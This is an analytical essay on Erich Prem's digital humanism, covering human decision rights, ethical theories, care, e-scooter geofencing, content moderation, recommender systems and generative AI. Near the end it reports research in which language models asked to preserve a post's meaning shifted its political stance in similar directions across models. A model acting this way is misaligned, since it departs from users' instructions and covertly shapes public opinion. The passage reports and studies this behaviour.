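Prem keeps them apart and makes their difference a principle. By Orlikowski's standard, he is a humanist who has listened to the critics. Coeckelbergh, who calls himself a "critical friend" of the movement, argues for a more posthumanist digital humanism, which implies that the movement is not yet posthumanist enough for him. Prem's conclusion follows only from his own broad definition, and he admits that writers use these terms inconsistently. "Self-critical humanism" would be a less confusing name for his position.

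### Against improving or replacing people

Prem objects to transhumanism because it treats people as weak, ill and mortal, and so in need of technical improvement, perhaps until they no longer die. He would rather improve the technology, since "humans are simply the best humans that we can and should consider". This objection is awkward to apply to medicine, because Prem praises digital technology for helping to save lives, and a pacemaker is a technical improvement to a weak body. He accepts that technology may support what people "can become as human beings", but he draws no line between treating an illness and enhancing someone who is healthy.

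Prem also asks what standard, other than a human one, could make an enhancement count as progress. Transhumanists can easily answer that a longer life with less pain is good by ordinary human standards. The question is a stronger objection to super-AI post-humanism, which Prem associates with the futurists Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil. If machines made people obsolete, no one would be left to benefit.

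Prem considers that future improbable, without giving reasons, and "completely alien in its disregard for the human". The moral objection is the better one because it doesn't depend on a forecast. Someone who expects machines to surpass humans can still agree that people and their societies are goals in themselves. Prem also concludes from this that nobody has a duty to serve technology or help it advance.

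### What Prem concedes

Prem calls the movement's response to digital problems "not yet fully convincing". When he wrote, digital humanism had no methodology, body of knowledge, curricula or institutes of its own, so he did not consider it a discipline. The textbook and the planned Vienna centre have since begun to fill some of these gaps, though neither amounts to a method.

Prem nevertheless argues that digital humanism differs from related fields. Science and technology studies, which examines technologies in their social setting, has had little influence on engineers. Human-centred computing pays less attention to power, and philosophers of technology do not build systems. Digital humanists are supposed to be both critical and constructive. But Prem also concedes that they have proposed few technical alternatives and that engineers cannot use digital humanism as a direct guideline for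 building systems. Constructive work was therefore still mostly an ambition in 2024, and EUDHIT's practical outputs are an attempt to provide it.

The movement's breadth is part of the difficulty. Prem wants to treat digital problems together because they cause one another. Cheap hardware made online platforms possible, the platforms collected personal data, companies used the data to predict behaviour, and the predictions made those companies powerful. A better privacy tool changes only one step in that sequence. These connections are a good reason for a broad analysis, but an engineer with a single product to build can't act on all of it, and Prem acknowledges the problem of practicability.

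He expects digital humanists to do better at setting limits and informing the public. There is some support for his hope about limits. Mesarčík and Slosiarová, in *Between Principle and Practice*, used Prem's five principles to assess the EU's AI Act and found that the law only partly fulfils them. The principles can evidently be used to evaluate legislation, but KInIT, a partner in Prem's EUDHIT project, hosts the paper, so it does not yet show that people far outside his circle have taken them up. His hope about informing the public looks less well supported. Vickers and Aumair (2025), in *Volkshochschulen im KI Zeitalter*, observed that the wider population knows neither the manifesto nor the term "digital humanism", and suspected that the manifesto's difficult language and its focus on business, technology and science were the reasons.

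Prem reports that companies are interested in digital humanism but reinterpret it as friendlier interfaces, inclusivity and occasionally environmental care. They find it harder to accept limits on their own power, and no principle can change that unless a law enforces it.

Prem does not resolve the philosophical problem of how people differ from machines. In computing, algorithms serve as models of practically everything, including living beings, which suggests that people and machines are equivalent. Yet digital humanists, who work with computers, still want to reserve a special place for people. The paradox is weaker than Prem makes it, because a model need not be the same kind of thing as what it represents. A simulated storm, for example, produces no real rain. Still, denying the equivalence does not explain where the difference lies, and Prem admits that drawing the line remains a challenge.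 He suggests that researchers may have to stop searching for defining features and take a more relational view that includes people's relationships with AI and robots. That would bring his fifth principle back towards the idea of care.

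## Human decisions, autonomy and democratic control of AI

Of the manifesto's demands, the fifth comes closest to a rule that someone could apply to a particular computer system. In TU Wien's English text, people must continue to make all decisions that "have the potential to affect individual or collective human rights", and must be accountable for them. Automated systems may support people in these decisions but not replace them. Prem paraphrased this in 2024 as a call for computer-supported decisions "whenever people are affected". His version covers far more decisions, because a decision can affect someone without affecting their rights.

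Prem did not comment on the change and may have meant only to summarise. The change is partly excusable because the manifesto mentions human rights when it states who must decide, but sets no such limit when it says automated systems should stay in a supporting role.

### Which decisions need a person?

Spam filters illustrate the problem with the wider rule. A spam filter affects people because it occasionally hides a job offer, but a human who had to approve each of its decisions would need to read the mail. That would be slow and would intrude on privacy more than the filter does. The manifesto's wording mostly excludes spam filters, although "potential to affect" can be read broadly. For example, a filter that hid messages from one political party would raise a question of free speech.

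Prem's wording clearly covers a bank's decision on a loan. The manifesto's wording covers it less clearly, because nobody has a human right to a loan. But people do have a right to equal treatment, and a scoring system built on past lending may disadvantage some groups. Applicants can rarely tell whether this has happened, so there is a good case for including all credit scoring. Even then, a clerk who approves every score within seconds would satisfy both versions, since neither specifies how much time, information or freedom to disagree the clerk must have.

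Hospital triage falls under both versions, because a mistake can kill a patient. In a 2026 talk, Prem used the example of eTriage, a check-in system for emergency departments in which patients enter their history on a tablet and the software ranks them by clinical need. The software merely supports a human decision if a nurse reviews the ranking, but a patient it ranks near the bottom may wait a long time for that review. In a crowded department, the order in which staff see patients is a large part of the decision. Whether the software supports or replaces the nurse's judgment therefore depends partly on how many nurses are on duty.

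A workable rule probably lies between the two wordings and accounts for how serious a mistake would be and whether anyone could reverse it in time.

One way to narrow the rule is to let the affected person choose whether a human decides. Prem lists proposals for a right to a human decision among the subjects that need more research. He mentions them alongside the question of how far society should keep non-digital services for people who cannot or do not want to use digital tools. The manifesto's demand binds the decision maker in every case, whereas a right would apply only when someone invoked it. A rejected borrower might well ask for a human loan officer, for example, but hardly anyone would ask for a person to filter their spam.

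EU data protection law already contains a limited right of this kind. It restricts decisions made solely by automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and cases authorised by law. A full human right would presumably allow fewer exceptions. It would not guarantee better decisions, since loan officers have prejudices too. It would also cost money, because organisations would have to employ people to make the decisions.

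### Five kinds of ethics

Prem gave his 2026 talk, *Fragile Humans, Powerful Machines*, at the ACM Europe Digital Humanism Summer School at TU Wien, which ran from 6 to 10 July. He used five approaches to ethics to examine the supposed gap between weak people and strong machines.

Prem began with the principles that medical ethicists developed in response to unethical and criminal experiments on people. The American Belmont Report of 1979 connected each principle with a practice: respect for persons with informed consent, beneficence with an assessment of risks and benefits, and fairness with rules for choosing test subjects. The philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress used four principles: autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice. AI ethicists have added explainability, which has led to a field of research into systems that can explain their results.

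Prem and four colleagues from TU Wien had already expressed doubts about this approach in a paper on recommender systems, the software that selects videos, products or news for each user. *Digital Humanism and Norms in Recommender Systems* (Prem, Neidhardt and colleagues, 2023) objects that principles usually give little guidance on how to implement them, and that even an uncontested one such as fairness means different things for news, music and shopping. The same objection applies to Prem's own five principles of digital humanism.

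Consequentialists judge an action by its results alone, and Prem used eTriage to illustrate their approach. He listed three difficulties:

- nobody can know all the consequences in advance
- a good overall result may justify harming a minority
- the calculation demands more than anyone can measure or achieve.

The second is the most serious for triage. A system could shorten the average wait while regularly misjudging patients who describe their symptoms in a foreign language, and no one could detect this from the average alone.

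Duty ethics rules out such a trade because it forbids treating people as mere means. Prem quoted a German government ethics commission, which concluded in 2017 that genuine dilemmas between one human life and another depend on the actual situation, so engineers cannot standardise them or program an ethically unquestionable answer. This supports leaving such decisions to people, but a self-driving car has no time to ask a human in an emergency. Its engineers have to decide beforehand what it will do, even if they decide only that it should brake.

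Virtue ethics focuses on the character of programmers, entrepreneurs and politicians. Prem's role models include Katie Moussouris, known for ethical hacking, and René Carmille, whom he describes as the statistician who saved thousands. Carmille worked in occupied France and is remembered for obstructing the use of punched-card records against Jews. His case also supports keeping decisions in human hands, because an official can refuse to carry out an unjust order, while full automation leaves no official who could refuse.

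The remaining approach, care ethics, contributes most to Prem's own position, but he doesn't choose one theory over the others. He concludes that ethics offers guidance and helps designers understand the implications of their choices, but is "not a path to one correct design". The triage example supports this. A consequentialist would want figures on waiting times and deaths, while a care ethicist would ask what happens to a frightened patient who cannot use the tablet. A hospital needs both kinds of information and must still decide how to weigh them.

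### From fragility to care

Prem argues from human fragility. People are easily harmed, so they depend on one another (his slides have "dependability", but he evidently means dependence). This dependence gives rise to a duty of care, society and cooperation. He concludes that digital technology must protect people as they are, "not how they might be", and that fragility is not an error for engineers to correct.

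One person's dependence on another does not by itself establish what the other owes. If it did, every powerful company would have duties simply because its customers could not do without it. Prem would probably welcome that conclusion, and he can reach it by adding the premise that people who have power over others should use it with regard for those others' interests. The duty then falls on the designers and owners of software, because software itself cannot owe anyone anything.

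His conclusion matters in practice if "as they are" describes the users a company designs for. Real users are tired and distracted, and they agree to terms they have not read. A designer who accepts this will not treat a click on a long consent form as proof that the user understood it.

The conclusion goes too far as a general rule. Schools exist because of what children might become, and Prem accepts that technology may help people to develop. Dependence can have social value without every weakness being worth keeping. Short-sightedness makes people depend on opticians, but that is no reason to leave it uncorrected. The argument is a better reason to protect weak people than a guide to which weaknesses should remain.

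Care can also become paternalism. Someone who sees users as fragile may start making choices for them and dismiss their objections as further evidence that they need help. Older and disabled people have particular reason to worry, because a monitoring system that keeps them safe can also report every movement to relatives or an insurer.

Prem replies that digital design should be a continuous democratic process. Public debate produces norms, engineers turn the norms into designs and products, and analysis of the products leads to further debate. The people being protected would thus have a say in what that protection involves and could later change it.

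This is a good answer to paternalism by companies, but a weaker one to paternalism by majorities. Voters can approve a monitoring system that most of them will never live under. The process therefore needs limits that a majority cannot remove, and Prem can draw them from dignity and human rights. He also leaves open who should take part and which of the thousands of products released each year deserve a debate. In a statement on generative AI, the Digital Humanism Initiative was more concrete about participation, pledging to organise citizens' assemblies and digital forms of deliberation.

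### Two kinds of e-scooter

Prem places digital systems on a scale according to how much they leave to their users, from complete autonomy through shared responsibility, guidance or persuasion, and paternalism to regulation and enforcement. He illustrates it with two e-scooters. One warns its rider when it detects that they are on the pavement, to "nudge riders towards a more appropriate behaviour", in the words of a description he quotes. The other uses geofencing, comparing its location with a digital map of restricted zones and controlling the rider's speed accordingly.

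| | Scooter that warns | Scooter that controls speed |
|---|---|---|
| Place on the scale | Guidance or persuasion | Enforcement |
| Who decides how fast to ride on the pavement | The rider | Whoever sets the zones and speed limits |
| What the company controls | The detection system and the warning | The map, the software and the motor |
| What happens if the system is wrong | The rider ignores a false warning | The scooter slows down on an open road |

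When a scooter only warns about bad riding, the rider keeps the final choice, but the company decides what counts as bad riding and may learn where each customer goes. With geofencing, the company also takes over the choice of speed, either for its own reasons or on behalf of the city. A hacker who got into the system could gain the same power. Prem thinks digital technology in general shifts power from the individual to organisations and to other individuals, including designers and hackers.

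Slowing the scooter, rather than just warning the rider, can also be defended on humanist grounds. Pavement riding mainly endangers pedestrians, who are more fragile than the rider and never agreed to the risk. Slowing the scooter to protect them is not paternalism, because it does not protect riders from their own choices. A speed limit that an elected council has debated and can repeal may also be more democratic than a nudge a company designed in private. Prem sums up the digital humanist position as "human autonomy + democracy", but in the scooter example autonomy and democracy can favour different designs.

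The example also counts against his paraphrase of the manifesto. Geofencing affects people and works without a human decision in each case, so the 2024 wording would forbid it. It would be more sensible to require that accountable people set the rule and that riders can challenge mistakes.

### Machines that enforce norms

Prem had discussed automatic enforcement before the 2026 talk, in a lecture titled "Good AI Versus the Totalitarian Enforcement of Norms" at the Austrian Research Institute for Artificial Intelligence (OFAI) on 8 November 2023. According to the announcement (OFAI, 2023), he planned to discuss technical solutions to ethical problems, such as model cards (short documents that describe an AI model and its limits) and rules for online discourse. He also planned to criticise "technical solutionism", the habit of treating social problems as engineering tasks, and the "totalitarian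 tendencies" of AI-based norm enforcement.

The announcement does not define "totalitarian", but the scooter example suggests what he might mean. People can break a traffic law, and a police officer can overlook a breach by someone rushing to hospital. Software that makes the breach impossible leaves no room for excuses, protest or civil disobedience. The word is too strong for a slow scooter, but it fits better where one authority controls many such systems at once.

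Online speech is a more important case. In *A Brave New World of Mediated Online Discourse*, a February 2022 column in Communications of the ACM, Prem asked whether AI was "up to the task" of managing discussion on social networks. He returned to the subject with Brigitte Krenn in *On Algorithmic Content Moderation* (2024), where they describe content moderation as screening users' posts to judge whether they are appropriate for a given site, locality or jurisdiction. Most technical systems do this with classifiers, which assign each post to one of several predefined categories.

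Whoever defines the categories therefore has considerable power over public debate. *Freedom of Expression in the Digital Public Sphere*, a policy brief Prem wrote with Cowls, Darius and colleagues, describes the large platforms as privately owned infrastructure for public discussion, whose owners can set their own terms for taking part. It addresses the resulting gaps in information and accountability.

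The manifesto's narrower rule is also hard to apply to moderation. Freedom of expression is a human right, so a person would have to decide on every removal, which is hardly feasible on a large platform. A right to a human decision works better here, because software could make the first judgement and a person could hear the appeal.

Recommender systems enforce norms less visibly, by determining what people see first. Prem and colleagues argue that these systems often follow an unstated norm, because businesses build many of them to maximise profit and not just to help consumers. They add that power and knowledge reinforce each other. A company uses what it knows about a user to make recommendations and learns more from the user's reactions, while its intentions often remain hidden. In *Beyond Personalization*, a talk at the summer school where Prem also spoke, Neidhardt (2026) said that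 recommendations reportedly account for over 70% of viewing time on YouTube.

The remedy in the 2023 paper is to put personalisation under the user's control. Companies would disclose what their systems optimise, and users could inspect and correct the profile a system has of them. Ideally, the profile would be stored outside the service, so users could take it to a competitor. The EU's Digital Services Act gives users some of this control by requiring very large platforms to offer recommendations not based on profiling.

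Giving users control over their feeds is one of the few proposals from Prem and his co-authors that an engineer could build. It conflicts somewhat with their other aim of strengthening democracy through recommendations, because users who control their feeds may choose to see only opinions they share. The paper mentions diversity as the main existing technique for serving democracy, but does not explain what a designer should do when users switch it off.

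The paper is stricter than the manifesto in one respect. It discusses software that might advise caregivers to stop caring for an elderly person because of their predicted life expectancy. Prem and colleagues report the view that such recommendations are "in principle not for algorithms to make", even though a human would make the final decision. This implies that it may be wrong to use a machine even to support the gravest human decisions. The view is reasonable because a caregiver under pressure may find it hard to ignore the software's recommendation.

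They go further and state that recommendations "affecting other people's livelihood" are incompatible with human dignity. Taken literally, this would rule out recommending one musician over another, because musicians need listeners to earn a living. They probably meant matters of life and death.

### The 2019 diagnosis and current AI

In his 2026 talk, Prem called the manifesto's diagnosis "still largely valid today". He found this surprising because the manifesto came out before generative AI changed how people work, whom they ask for advice and how they see themselves. The diagnosis holds up better than some of the manifesto's demands.

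The manifesto's concern about market power applies easily to generative AI. In its March statement *ChatGPT* (2023), the Digital Humanism Initiative warned that the cost of training large models was concentrating power in a few companies and governments, and that universities were less and less able to keep up. It called the public release of such systems a huge field experiment on users "without our consent" and demanded democratic control. It also described the models as lacking reasoning and abstraction. This is no longer true of the leading models, but the argument about power does not depend on that claim.

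The statement has no individual signatories. Helga Nowotny and George Metakides presented it on 28 March, with Werthner as moderator, according to TU Wien Informatics' *Statement of the Digital Humanism Initiative on ChatGPT* (2023). Neither page names Prem, so the statement is evidence of the movement's position but not necessarily of his.

The manifesto's concerns about surveillance and automated decisions also remain relevant, as credit scoring and triage show. But the manifesto does not mention chatbots that people consult for advice, and its fifth demand does little about them. Someone who asks a chatbot and then makes up their own mind has made a human decision with machine support, as the manifesto requires, even though the chatbot's advice influenced that decision.

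Research from 2026 indicates that this influence can be political. Stratis Tsirtsis and colleagues studied AI tools that help people write and edit social media posts. The Oxford Internet Institute reports that language models regularly shifted a post's position on controversial subjects, although they were instructed to preserve the user's meaning. Different models tended to push posts in similar directions. The manifesto blamed social media for driving opinions, but these tools change what people say as well as what they see. Restoring competition, the manifesto's remedy for monopolies, would not help much if the competing products had the same bias.

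AI agents cause the opposite problem because they carry out a series of actions towards a goal without asking for approval at each step, so there may be no human decision to support. In his talk, Prem separates "autonomous action", such as self-driving cars and robots, from software that only assists a decision, but he does not adapt the manifesto's rule to autonomous action. Applied strictly, the rule would require an agent to stop whenever its next step might affect someone's rights. The agent would first have to recognise such a step, which is itself a judgement the manifesto reserves for people.
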